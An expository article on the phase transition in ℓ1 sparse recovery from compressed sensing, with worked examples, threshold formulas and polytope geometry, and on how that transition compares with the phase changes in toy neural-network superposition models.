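# The sharp phase transition in sparse recovery, its universality, and the phase boundaries of toy superposition models

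## What are sparse recovery and superposition, and why compare them?

Sparse recovery is the problem of reconstructing a long vector from a small number of linear measurements when most of the vector's entries are zero. It is the central problem of compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing whose uses include faster MRI scans. Recovery can work with far fewer measurements than the vector has entries. But as the number of random measurements decreases, the chance of success falls from nearly one to nearly zero over a narrow range, which shrinks relative to the vector's length as the problem grows.

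Superposition is a term from neural network research. A layer of a network holds its information in a vector of activations, which many researchers treat as a sum of directions, one for each feature present in the input. A feature is a property of the input, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog. A layer with m activations can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, it represents more than m features by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks in which this happens. As they varied how sparse and how important the features were, the arrangement of the directions changed abruptly.

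In both sparse recovery and superposition, a wide matrix compresses a sparse vector, which then has to be recovered from the compressed version. If the abrupt changes in the networks occurred at the boundary known from compressed sensing, we could use existing theory to calculate how many features a layer of a given width can carry. Otherwise, the similarity between the two problems is a poor guide to how networks behave.

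### More unknowns than equations

Let x be an unknown vector with N entries, k of them nonzero, and let A be a matrix with m rows and N columns, where m is smaller than N. The measurements are y = Ax. Because A has more columns than rows, some nonzero vector z satisfies Az = 0, and x + tz gives the same measurements as x for every number t. The equations therefore have infinitely many solutions, so y alone does not determine x.

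Knowing that the vector is sparse supplies the missing information, and the obvious rule is to take the solution with the fewest nonzero entries. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007) note in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* that this rule recovers every vector with at most m/2 nonzeros, provided that any m columns of A are linearly independent. If two different k-sparse vectors had the same measurements, A would send their difference to zero. That difference has at most 2k nonzeros, so this is impossible when 2k is at most m. But searching for the sparsest solution is difficult. For N = 200 and k = 20, there are about 10²⁷ possible sets of positions for the nonzeros.

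ℓ1 recovery replaces the count of nonzeros with the sum of absolute values:

minimise |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_N| subject to Ax = y.

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. If the entries of x cannot be negative, adding that constraint reduces the objective to the plain sum of the entries.

The substitution sometimes gives the wrong answer, as Candès and colleagues show with an example in three unknowns. Their matrix has rows (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and the true vector is (0, 1, 0), so the measurements are (1, 1). The matrix sends (1, −3, 1) to zero, so the solutions are the points (t, 1 − 3t, t). The sum of absolute values along this line is 2|t| + |1 − 3t|, which is 1 at the true vector (t = 0) but reaches its minimum of 2/3 at t = 1/3. ℓ1 recovery therefore returns (1/3, 0, 1/3). Requiring the entries to be nonnegative would not help, since the wrong answer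 also meets that constraint.

If the true vector is instead (1, 0, 0), the solutions for the same matrix are (1 + t, −3t, t). The sum of absolute values is |1 + t| + 4|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so the method recovers the true vector. By symmetry, it also recovers (0, 0, 1). With this matrix, the method thus recovers a single active entry in two of the three positions, which is why the theory has to be about the share of sparse vectors for which the method works.

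Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, describe a recovery problem by two ratios, the undersampling ratio δ = m/N, which is the number of measurements per entry of the unknown vector, and the sparsity ratio ρ = k/m, which is the number of nonzero entries per measurement. For large random Gaussian matrices, one curve in the (δ, ρ) plane separates problems where ℓ1 recovery almost always succeeds from those where it almost always fails. In their experiments, they count a recovery as successful only if it matches the whole true vector to six digits.

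### The toy model

The network of Elhage and colleagues does nothing except compress its input and reconstruct it. The input x has N entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a value uniform on [0, 1]. A matrix W with m rows and N columns produces the hidden vector h = Wx, and the output is

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of N adjustable offsets, the biases. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts W and b to reduce a weighted squared error,

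L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A positive bias allows the network to output the average value of a feature that it does not carry, and a negative one cuts off small spurious signals. The ReLU is essential. Without it, the best network keeps the m most important features and discards the rest, however sparse the input is.

With the ReLU, a feature can be dropped, dedicated, or in superposition. If it is dropped, its column of W shrinks to zero and its output is constant. A dedicated feature has a direction perpendicular to all the others. A feature in superposition has a direction that overlaps others. In one of the paper's examples, five features of unequal importance share two dimensions. When every feature is always active, the two most important get dedicated dimensions and training drops the other three. At p = 0.2, the top four form two pairs of opposite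 directions and the fifth is still dropped. At p = 0.1, all five are represented, and their directions form a pentagon.

If the model drops a feature, its best constant guess for that feature is the mean, p/2. The expected squared error is then p/3 − p²/4, or about 0.031 at p = 0.1, and the loss multiplies this error by the feature's importance. Training keeps a feature when representing it reduces the loss by more than its overlap with other features adds.

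*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents red, green and blue by three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart. These vectors sum to zero, so adding the same amount of all three colours does not move the point. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) therefore land on the same point. If at most two colours are present, each point comes from only one mixture. ℓ1 recovery with nonnegative entries always finds that mixture, because it lowers the three amounts equally until one of them reaches zero.

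The toy decoder does worse. With zero bias, it recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly, because the ReLU removes the negative entries from the intermediate result (1, −½, −½). But it turns (1, 1, 0) into (½, ½, 0), which has the right colours at half strength, and (1, 0.3, 0) into (0.85, 0, 0), which loses the weaker colour. Making the columns long enough to correct the output for (1, 1, 0) would spoil the recovery of (1, 0, 0), and a common bias does not remove this conflict.

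### From network settings to a point in the plane

A toy model has no fixed k, but on average pN features are active. Setting k = pN gives

δ = m/N and ρ = pN/m = p/δ.

Making the features sparser moves a network straight down in the (δ, ρ) plane. Changing its width at fixed p moves it along the curve δρ = p. The table converts the network sizes that Elhage and colleagues used to (δ, ρ) coordinates. Its last column gives the standard deviation of k/m across inputs, √(Np(1 − p))/m.

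| Features N | Dimensions m | δ | ρ | ρ at p = 0.1 | Spread of k/m at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 2p | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.5p | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 2.5p | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 4p | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.25 | 4p | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 30 | 0.075 | 13.3p | 1.33 | 0.20 |

A single point describes the smallest networks poorly. With two features and one dimension, k/m can only be 0, 1 or 2, so no input has the average value, which is 0.2 at p = 0.1. At that p, 81% of inputs are entirely zero. The networks with 20 and 80 features have the same average k/m, but the spread is half as large with 80 features.

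The last row shows another mismatch. When ℓ1 recovery has a unique solution, that solution has at most m nonzero entries, so recovery is impossible above ρ = 1. A toy model reaches ρ = 1 when p = δ. At p = 0.1, the network with 400 features has about forty active features in thirty dimensions, too many for ℓ1 to recover the full vector, but training still finds a best W.

The network can do so partly because it may drop features. Suppose that r of the N features survive. The dropped features contribute nothing to the hidden vector, so the remaining recovery problem has δ = m/r and ρ = pr/m. The product is still p, so dropping features moves the network along the curve δρ = p towards easier problems. In the five-feature example at p = 0.2, dropping one feature moves the network from (0.4, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.4). If only m features survive, the network reaches (1, p), where each feature can have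 its own dimension. Compressed sensing doesn't allow this, because all N entries must be recovered.

### The parallel noted in 2022

In their discussion of related work, Elhage and colleagues noted that compressed sensing also has sharp phase changes. In a plane of sparsity and dimension, recovery is almost certain to succeed on one side of the boundary and almost certain to fail on the other. These phase changes concern recovery of the whole vector, whereas the ones Elhage and colleagues found concern what happens to individual features, and they saw no immediate way to connect the two. They called the parallel "suspicious" and listed the possible connection among their open problems.

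They also named four differences:

- A compressed-sensing algorithm solves an optimisation problem, while the toy model has one linear map and one ReLU to work with, which makes it a much weaker decoder.
- Compressed sensing counts the nonzero entries, while the toy model fixes the probability that each entry is nonzero. In large systems this matters little, because the count stays close to its mean.
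- Compressed sensing needs a measurement matrix with suitable structure, roughly one whose columns are nearly perpendicular. The toy model learns its matrix and often ignores many inputs to make the others easier to recover.
- Features in the toy model differ in importance, so the network can sacrifice some for the sake of others.

The two fields also use "phase change" in different senses. In compressed sensing, the jump is a true discontinuity only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, and at finite size the success rate falls quickly but smoothly. Elhage and colleagues apply the term to any discontinuous change, including one in a network with two features and a single dimension, where the loss curves of two arrangements cross and the best W switches from one to the other. Their boundary marks where the best matrix changes, whereas the compressed-sensing boundary marks where recovery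 stops working for a given matrix. This difference is probably deeper than any of the four on the list.

They used the theory to bound the number of features in superposition. In various settings, recovering a k-sparse vector requires m to be at least of order k log(N/k). With k = pN, this means N can be at most some constant times m/(p log(1/p)). The bound is linear in m and grows steeply with sparsity, since the factor 1/(p log(1/p)) is about 22 at p = 0.01 and about 145 at p = 0.001. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) later reported the same k log(N/k) scaling for the width at which trained toy models with 10,000 features represent every feature. A shared scaling is weaker evidence than a shared boundary, because the constants could still differ.

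### Success, decoder and matrix

The phase boundaries would match only if the two problems used the same definition of success, the same decoder and the same matrix.

Requiring the whole vector to be right is much stricter than scoring each feature separately. If a network with 400 features read each one correctly 99% of the time, independently, it would get the entire vector right about 2% of the time. The toy model's loss is looser still, since it measures average error and doesn't require exact values. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use another standard, in which the entries are 0 or 1 and the toy decoder succeeds if it finds the right set of active features. They prove that, for a random set and suitably spread directions, the decoder can handle a number of active features of order m/log N. If the same decoder has to work for every set of a given size, the number falls to order √m, even when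 the directions are all equally far apart.

Decoders differ just as much. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two features stored in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of both, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. For larger problems, they report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features, while sparse optimisation can work with a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. They add that bounds that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, distributions of feature values or permitted errors.

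The theorem behind the compressed-sensing curve assumes a matrix with independent Gaussian entries. There is no reason to expect a trained W to look like that, since opposite pairs and pentagons are highly ordered. Even two 2×3 matrices can behave very differently. If the three columns point in directions 120 degrees apart, ℓ1 recovery with nonnegative entries succeeds whenever at most two features are active. With the matrix of Candès and colleagues, it fails on (0, 1, 0), which has only one active feature.

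## At what sparsity does ℓ1 recovery fail?

A simulation can locate the point of failure. For chosen values of N, m and k, it draws a Gaussian matrix A, puts k nonzero values at random positions in a vector x, computes y = Ax, and runs ℓ1 recovery on y. Repeating this many times gives the success rate at one point of the (δ, ρ) plane.

Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, ran 50 such trials for each combination of k and m, at N = 100 and again at N = 600. For a given k, recovery almost always failed when m was small and almost always succeeded when m was large. The range of m between these extremes was narrower, relative to N, at N = 600. Jørgensen and Sidky (2018), in *How little data is enough*, mapped the plane with 83,200 recovery problems, 100 at each point. The success rate was close to 1 below a rising curve and close to 0 above it. The line of 50% success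 followed the theoretical curve for Gaussian matrices.

This recovery curve runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At δ = 1 the matrix is square and the equations determine x. As δ falls, ℓ1 recovery can handle fewer active entries per measurement.

### Why the sizes of the nonzero entries do not matter

The simulation needs some rule for choosing the nonzero values, but any rule gives the same success rate. To see why, take a vector z with Az = 0 and move from x to x + tz, where t is small and positive. The measurements stay the same, and the sum of absolute values changes by t times

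Σ sign(xᵢ) zᵢ (over active entries) + Σ |zᵢ| (over inactive entries).

ℓ1 recovery succeeds exactly when this quantity is positive for every nonzero z that A sends to zero. Small steps are enough to check, because the sum of absolute values is convex. If some distant solution had a sum as small as that of x, the points just next to x in its direction would too. The condition depends on which entries of x are active and on their signs, but not on their sizes.

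With the 2×3 matrix of Candès and colleagues, for instance, recovery fails on (0, a, 0) for every positive a, because the quantity is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 in the direction (1, −3, 1). Recovery succeeds on (a, 0, 0) for every positive a, because the quantity is 5 in that direction and 3 in the opposite one. If the entries cannot be negative, the only change is that directions that would make an inactive entry negative no longer count.

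The argument assumes exact measurements. With noise, a small enough entry would be lost. The argument also applies only to ℓ1 recovery. Donoho and Tanner point out that the sizes of the entries can matter for other algorithms that look for sparse solutions.

### Most sparse vectors, or all of them

Because recovery doesn't depend on the sizes of the active entries, each matrix and each k give only finitely many cases. There is one case for each set of k active positions, or 2ᵏ for each set if the signs can vary. Below the weak threshold, the share of cases in which recovery fails tends to zero as the problem grows. Below the strong threshold, the expected number of failing cases tends to zero, so with high probability one matrix works for all of them.

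The weak threshold is much higher than the strong one. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) gives, for δ = 1/2, weak and strong thresholds of 0.558 and 0.134 for nonnegative vectors, and 0.385 and 0.089 for signed vectors. With 2,000 nonnegative entries and 1,000 measurements, ℓ1 recovery therefore works for most sets of up to about 558 active entries, but it works for every set only up to about 133. At k = 200 there are about 10²⁸¹ possible sets. Even if recovery failed for only one in 10²⁰⁰ of them, it would still fail for about 10⁸¹ sets.

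The relevant threshold depends on how the sparse vectors are chosen. In Donoho and Tanner's example, transmission corrupts k numbers in a message, and the receiver uses ℓ1 recovery to find the errors. The weak threshold applies if the errors fall at random, but only the strong threshold guarantees recovery if an opponent who knows the matrix chooses the worst positions. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues draws its active features at random, so the weak threshold is the natural comparison.

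### A formula for the recovery curve

The original calculation of the curve used the geometry of polytopes and involved quite complicated expressions. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, found a much shorter formula by tracking the error of an iterative algorithm, approximate message passing (AMP). Let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function, and define

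g(z) = (1 + z²)Φ(−z) − zφ(z).

This is the average squared amount by which a standard normal variable exceeds z, counting zero when it does not. The weak threshold is then

ρ(δ) = max over z ≥ 0 of [1 − (κ/δ) g(z)] / [1 + z² − κ g(z)],

with κ = 1 for nonnegative vectors and κ = 2 for signed ones. In the algorithm, z is a cut-off below which an estimate becomes zero. The factor κ is 2 for signed vectors because noise on an inactive entry can pass the cut-off on either side. Donoho and colleagues compared the formula with the polytope calculation numerically and found that the two agreed to within the precision of the computation.

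For nonnegative vectors with δ = 1/4, for example, g is 0.0937 and the fraction is 0.364 at z = 0.9, while at z = 1, g is 0.0753 and the fraction is 0.363. The fraction reaches its maximum, 0.365, at about z = 0.94. The table below lists the formula's values for this and other values of δ. The p column gives the activation probability that would put a toy model with N features, m dimensions and an average of k active features on the nonnegative curve.

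| N/m | δ | ρ, nonnegative | p = ρδ | Measurements per active entry, m/k | 2 log(N/m) | ρ, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.558 | 0.279 | 1.79 | 1.39 | 0.386 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.365 | 0.091 | 2.74 | 2.77 | 0.267 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.264 | 0.033 | 3.79 | 4.16 | 0.204 |
| 13.3 | 0.075 | 0.217 | 0.016 | 4.62 | 5.18 | 0.173 |
| 32.6 | 0.0307 | 0.163 | 0.005 | 6.13 | 6.97 | 0.136 |

The fourth row has the proportions of the toy model with 400 features and 30 dimensions. With nonnegative entries, ℓ1 recovery at those proportions fails beyond about 6.5 active features, or p = 0.016. At p = 0.1 the network has about 40 active features, roughly six times that limit. The networks with four features per dimension are much closer to the curve, which is at p = 0.091 for that ratio, so p = 0.1 is just on the failing side. In the last row, a layer has to represent 10,000 features, of which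 50 are active at a time, and ℓ1 recovery needs about 307 dimensions.

At a fixed p = 0.1, the nonnegative curve allows about 3.8 features per dimension. If its directions behaved like Gaussian ones, a network with 30 dimensions could therefore keep about 113 of its 400 features and ℓ1 could still recover them.

Nonnegativity helps by an amount that has a simple description. Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2013), in *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, write both curves in terms of the optimal cut-off z. Rearranging their expressions gives ρ = 1 − zΦ(−z)/φ(z) on both curves, together with

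(N − k)/m = z/φ(z) for nonnegative vectors, and z/(2φ(z)) for signed vectors.

For fixed numbers of measurements and active entries, recovery can therefore handle twice as many inactive entries when the vector is nonnegative as when it is signed. With m = 30 and k = 6.5, a nonnegative vector can have about 400 entries and a signed one about 203.

### When features far outnumber dimensions

As δ goes to zero, Donoho and Tanner's 2005 paper shows that both weak thresholds approach 1/(2 log(1/δ)), where the logarithm is natural. The number of measurements required is then

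m ≈ 2k log(N/m).

The leading constant is the same for nonnegative and signed vectors, which surprised Donoho and Tanner because the two curves are far apart at moderate δ. The constants agree because doubling N adds only log 2 to a logarithm that keeps growing. For 10,000 entries with 50 active, signed recovery needs about 355 measurements, 16% more than the 307 needed for nonnegative recovery. At δ = 1/2, the signed and nonnegative values of ρ differ by 45%.

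The approximation is useful for rough planning but converges slowly. For nonnegative vectors, it gives too few measurements at N/m = 2, is nearly exact at N/m = 4, and is 10 to 14% too high in the last three rows of the table. The error is still about 12% at N/m = 1,000. Solving m = 2k log(N/m) for N = 10,000 and k = 50 gives 339 measurements, which is between the two correct values.

For the strong threshold the constant rises from 2 to 2e, or about 5.4:

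m ≈ 2e k log(N/(2√π m)) for nonnegative vectors,

with √π in place of 2√π for signed ones. In the limit, a guarantee for every vector thus costs e times as many measurements per active entry as one for most vectors. At δ = 1/2 the strong threshold is more than four times lower than the weak one, so the limit understates the cost at moderate widths. For the example with 10,000 entries and 50 active, the strong approximation gives about 480 measurements. Even that is too low, because the approximate strong threshold lies above the true one and approaches it slowly.

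### Vectors confined to a box

Sometimes we know in advance that every entry lies between two bounds. In infrared absorption spectroscopy, for example, each entry is a proportion between 0 and 1, and most entries may be exactly 0 or exactly 1. Recovery then means finding any vector that fits the measurements and stays within the bounds, with no objective to minimise. It succeeds if only one such vector exists. Here k counts the entries strictly between the bounds.

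Donoho and Tanner (2008), in *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications*, proved that the weak threshold is

ρ = 2 − 1/δ for δ above 1/2, and zero otherwise.

They also found the exact success probability at any finite size. No equally simple formula is known for ℓ1 recovery. For a Gaussian matrix, the probability equals that of getting at most m − k − 1 heads in N − k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. About half the tosses come up heads, so success changes from likely to unlikely where m − k is half of N − k, which gives the threshold above, k = 2m − N. At this k, the success probability is one half for every N.

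The box has no useful strong threshold, because every matrix A with more columns than rows fails for at least one corner of the box, even though a corner has no entries between the bounds. Such a matrix has a nonzero z with Az = 0. Let x be the corner that is 0 wherever z is positive and 1 everywhere else. A small step from x in the direction of z stays inside the box and leaves the measurements unchanged, so x is not the only solution.

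Inputs to the toy model also lie between 0 and 1, but this constraint cannot replace minimising the sum. Donoho and Tanner showed that if the matrix entries have a symmetric distribution and recovery uses only the nonnegativity of the inputs, the threshold is again 2 − 1/δ, or zero where that is negative, as it is at δ = 0.25 and 0.075. Adding the upper bound to nonnegative ℓ1 recovery would not help either. Whether recovery succeeds depends on small changes to the inputs, and these stay below the bound because active inputs almost never equal 1 exactly.

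### How the transition sharpens

By the coin-tossing formula, the transition narrows relative to N as the problem grows. For a box problem with N = 200 and m = 150, the threshold is k = 100, and the success probability falls from about 97% at k = 80 to about 1% at k = 120. With N = 20,000 and m = 15,000, the threshold is k = 10,000, and the probability falls from about 98% at k = 9,800 to about 2% at k = 10,200. This range is 400 entries wide instead of 40, but that is only 2% of N instead of 20%. The spread in the number of heads is proportional to √N, so its share of N falls as 1/√N.

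ℓ1 recovery behaves the same way. In simulations with Gaussian matrices and signed vectors, Donoho and Tanner fitted the success rate by

Φ((ρ(δ) − ρ)/w),

the smooth S-shaped curve of a normal distribution, and measured its width w at N = 200, 400 and 1,600. The product √N·w stayed between 0.62 and 0.73 at all the values of δ they report. At δ = 0.4 and N = 200, this means that the success rate drops from 90% to 10% between roughly k = 22 and k = 32. At N = 1,600 the drop runs from about 203 to 229. The point of 50% success lay slightly above the theoretical curve, by less than two entries, and the gap in ρ shrank roughly as 1/N. At these sizes, the error in the location of the threshold is thus much smaller than the width of the window.

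An example in Donoho and Tanner's *Precise Undersampling Theorems* gives a rough check on these numbers. They tried to recover signed vectors with 1,600 entries, 128 of them nonzero, from 481 measurements, and succeeded in about 95.5% of cases. For these dimensions, the recovery curve gives a threshold of k = 140 nonzero entries, and the fitted width then predicts a success rate of about 93%. The measurements were random Fourier coefficients, not Gaussian, so there was no reason to expect exact agreement.

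Proofs confirm the √N scaling. Amelunxen and colleagues prove that the success probability is at least 1 − η when m is √(8 log(4/η))·√N or more above the threshold, and at most η when m is at least that far below it. For η = 0.01 and N = 1,600, this margin is 277 measurements on each side. At δ = 0.4, the fitted curve reaches 99% and 1% only about 44 measurements from the threshold, so the proven window is about six times as wide as the fitted one.

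Goldstein, Nourdin and Peccati (2014) explain the S-shape in *Gaussian Phase Transitions and Conic Intrinsic Volumes*. The success probability is nearly equal to the probability that a certain random whole number is at most m, and the geometry of the recovery problem determines that number's distribution. In the box problem, the number comes from coin tosses, so it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. Goldstein and colleagues prove a similar central limit theorem that covers ℓ1 recovery. The mean is the threshold value of m, and the standard deviation is at most the square root of twice that value. For the problem with 10,000 entries and a threshold of 307 measurements, the standard deviation is at most 25.

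Small toy models are far from this limit. For the network with 80 features and 20 dimensions, the nonnegative curve gives a threshold of 7.3 active features. Extrapolating the width measured for signed vectors to this smaller size and the nonnegative constraint suggests that ℓ1 success would fall from 90% to 10% between about five and nine active features. The toy model also fixes the probability p that each feature is active, so the number of active features, k, varies between inputs. At p = 0.091, k has a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with about 1.5 for the transition at fixed k. The transition would therefore be about twice as wide when plotted against p.

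## Why does the boundary lie where it does?

The formula for the recovery curve came from tracking the error of the approximate message passing algorithm. ℓ1 recovery itself has this limit for geometric reasons, and mathematicians have derived it in two ways. They have tracked the faces of a polytope through a random projection, and they have compared the size of a cone with the number of measurements.

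### Sparse vectors on the surface of a polytope

A polytope is the convex hull of a finite set of points, such as a polygon or a cube. Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies both the measurements and the output of ℓ1 recovery by that number, so it is enough to consider vectors whose absolute values add up to 1. Signed vectors of this kind form the surface of the cross-polytope,

C = {x : |x₁| + … + |x_N| ≤ 1}.

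Its 2N vertices are the unit vectors e₁, …, e_N and their negatives. For N = 3 it is an octahedron. Nonnegative vectors whose entries add up to 1 form the simplex,

T = {x : x₁ + … + x_N = 1, all xᵢ ≥ 0},

whose N vertices are e₁, …, e_N. For N = 3 it is a triangle.

A face is the set of points where some linear function reaches its maximum over the polytope. The faces of an octahedron are its 6 vertices, 12 edges and 8 triangles. A vector with k active entries is a weighted average of k unit vectors with the appropriate signs, so it lies inside the face whose vertices are those k points. For example, the vector (0.7, −0.3, 0) lies on the edge from e₁ to −e₂.

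Each choice of k active positions and their signs thus has its own face, of dimension k − 1. The sizes of the active entries do not affect whether ℓ1 recovery succeeds, so it succeeds either at every point inside a face or at none.

### Recovery succeeds when the face survives

The matrix A maps a polytope P in N dimensions to a polytope AP in m dimensions. The image of the cross-polytope is the convex hull of the columns of A and their negatives. Donoho and Tanner say that a face F of P survives projection if its image AF is a face of AP; otherwise AF passes through the interior of AP. If the columns of A have no accidental alignments, which is certain in practice for a Gaussian matrix, ℓ1 recovery succeeds for the vectors inside a face F of the cross-polytope exactly when F survives.

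P contains every allowed vector whose absolute values sum to at most 1. For signed vectors, P is the cross-polytope. For nonnegative vectors, P has to be the solid simplex, which has the origin as an additional vertex, because the entries of a competing solution may sum to less than 1.

Suppose first that F survives, and take x inside F. Some linear function λ on the m-dimensional space then equals a constant c on AF and is smaller than c at the images of all other vertices. Let x′ be any solution with a sum of at most 1. It is a weighted average of vertices of P, and λ(Ax′) = λ(Ax) = c, so all its weight is on the vertices of F. The images of those vertices are the corners of a simplex, so only one set of weights produces Ax, and therefore x′ = x.

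Suppose that F does not survive. Then Ax lies inside some larger face G of AP, possibly AP itself, and G contains the image of at least one vertex w outside F. The line from Aw through Ax stays in G for a short distance beyond Ax, up to a point u, so Ax is a mixture of Aw and u. Some point of P has the image u, and mixing it with w in the same proportions gives a second solution whose sum is at most 1, so ℓ1 recovery fails.

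With three unknowns and two measurements, the images can be drawn in the plane. The 2×3 matrix of Candès and colleagues has the columns (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). These columns and their negatives are the images of the octahedron's six vertices. But (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie inside the parallelogram formed by the other four points, so they are not vertices of the image, and recovery fails for vectors whose only nonzero entry is the second. Three columns of equal length, 120 degrees apart, map the octahedron to a regular hexagon, and all six vertices survive. The table lists how many faces survive for each matrix.

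| Columns of A | Nonnegative, k = 1 | Nonnegative, k = 2 | Signed, k = 1 | Signed, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 12 |
| 120 degrees apart | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 12 |

Each of the hexagon's six edges joins one column to the negative of another, so signed recovery with two active entries works only if they have opposite signs. It fails on (1, 1, 0) because (0, 0, −1) has the same image and half the sum of absolute values. With nonnegative entries, (0, 0, −1) is not allowed and all three edges of the triangle remain, so recovery works for any two active entries.

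The first matrix also shows why the origin has to be a vertex in the nonnegative case. The points (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2) form a triangle, so (1, 1) would count as a surviving vertex if the origin were left out. With the origin included, (1, 1) lies inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2), which agrees with the failure on (0, 1, 0).

For any fixed matrix A, the success rate over random positions and signs is thus the number of (k − 1)-dimensional faces of P that survive, divided by the total number of such faces. To find the curve, though, we need this ratio for a typical Gaussian matrix with many columns, where the shapes have too many dimensions to draw.

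### The chance that one face disappears

Recovery depends only on the null space of A, the set of vectors that A sends to zero. The null space of a Gaussian matrix has N − m dimensions and a uniformly random orientation. An orthogonal projection onto a random m-dimensional subspace has a null space with the same distribution, so results about random projections apply to Gaussian matrices.

Affentranger and Schneider (1992), in *Random Projections of Regular Simplices*, derived the expected number of surviving faces for any polytope. Their formula needs two kinds of angle, both expressed as fractions of a full turn or a full sphere. For a face F of a larger face G, the internal angle β(F, G) is the fraction of directions within the space of G that lead from a point inside F into G. At a corner of an equilateral triangle it is 60/360, or 1/6. The external angle γ(G, P) is the fraction of directions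 perpendicular to G that lead straight away from P. For one of the triangles of the octahedron it is 1/2, because one of the two perpendicular directions points outwards. The expected number of lost faces of dimension k − 1 is

2 Σ_F Σ_G β(F, G) γ(G, P),

where F runs over all faces of that dimension, and G over the faces that contain F and have dimension m + 1, m + 3, m + 5 and so on.

Each product in the sum is a probability. Suppose we draw a random Gaussian point and find the point nearest to it in the cone of all directions that lead from a point inside F into P. The nearest point lies in G's part of the cone if the random point's component within the space of G falls inside that part, which has probability β(F, G), and the remaining component points straight away from P, which has probability γ(G, P). The two components are independent, so the probabilities multiply.

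Adding the products for all faces G of dimension j gives the probability vⱼ that the nearest point lies in a j-dimensional face of the cone. Geometers call these numbers the conic intrinsic volumes. The chance that a particular face F disappears is

2(v_{m+1} + v_{m+3} + v_{m+5} + …).

For a vertex of the octahedron, school geometry is enough to work them out.

| Dimension j | Faces G that contain the vertex | β × γ for each | vⱼ |
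|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the vertex itself | 1 × 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 4 edges | 0.5 × 0.196 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 4 triangles | 0.167 × 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 3 | the octahedron | 0.108 × 1 | 0.108 |

With two measurements, a vertex disappears with probability 2 × 0.108 = 0.216. The null space is then a line, 0.108 is the fraction of directions that lead from the vertex into the octahedron, and the factor of 2 arises because the line extends in both directions from the vertex. With one measurement, the probability is 2 × 0.333, or two thirds. We can confirm this from the single equation a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ = y, whose smallest solution has its only nonzero entry where the coefficient is largest in absolute value. That is the right position in one case out of three.

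The angle between neighbouring triangles of the octahedron is 109.5 degrees, so by the same reasoning an edge disappears with probability 2 × 109.5/360 = 0.608. A random 2×3 Gaussian matrix therefore recovers, on average, 78% of signed vectors with one active entry and 39% of those with two. The expected numbers of surviving vertices and edges, 6 × 0.784 and 12 × 0.392, are both 4.70, because a polygon has as many edges as vertices. The projected octahedron is either a parallelogram or a hexagon, so an average of 4.70 vertices means that it is a parallelogram about 65% of the time. Most random matrices of this size therefore lose a pair of vertices, as the matrix of Candès and colleagues does.

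### Exponential growth and decay

For large N, the angles are tiny and the number of faces is huge. The recovery curve lies where these two effects balance. Vershik and Sporyshev first did this kind of calculation for the simplex, letting k, m and N grow in fixed proportion. Donoho (2006) did it for the cross-polytope in *High-Dimensional Centrally Symmetric Polytopes with Neighborliness Proportional to Dimension*.

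The symmetry of the cross-polytope simplifies the sum. Take a face F with k vertices. Apart from the whole polytope, the faces G that contain it are simplices with ℓ vertices each, and for a given ℓ they all have the same two angles. There are

2^(ℓ−k) × (N − k choose ℓ − k)

of them, since one has to choose ℓ − k further positions and a sign for each. This number grows exponentially with N when ℓ and k are fixed fractions of N.

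The external angle has a short formula. A direction leads straight away from the cross-polytope at G if its coordinates at the ℓ vertices of G are equal, after allowing for signs, and no other coordinate is larger in absolute value. For a Gaussian direction perpendicular to G, the probability of this is

γ = ∫₀^∞ φ(t) [2Φ(t/√ℓ) − 1]^(N−ℓ) dt.

The bracket is the probability that a given one of the other N − ℓ coordinates is small enough, and all of them must be. A larger t makes this more likely, but large values of t are rare. The integrand is therefore largest at a t of order √N, and by Laplace's method its value there determines how fast γ shrinks.

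The internal angle is harder to compute. Donoho shows that it is proportional to the probability density at zero of a sum of one normal variable and roughly one half-normal variable for each vertex that G adds to F. A half-normal variable is the absolute value of a normal variable. The sum is usually far above zero, so its density at zero is exponentially small, and the theory of large deviations gives the exponential rate.

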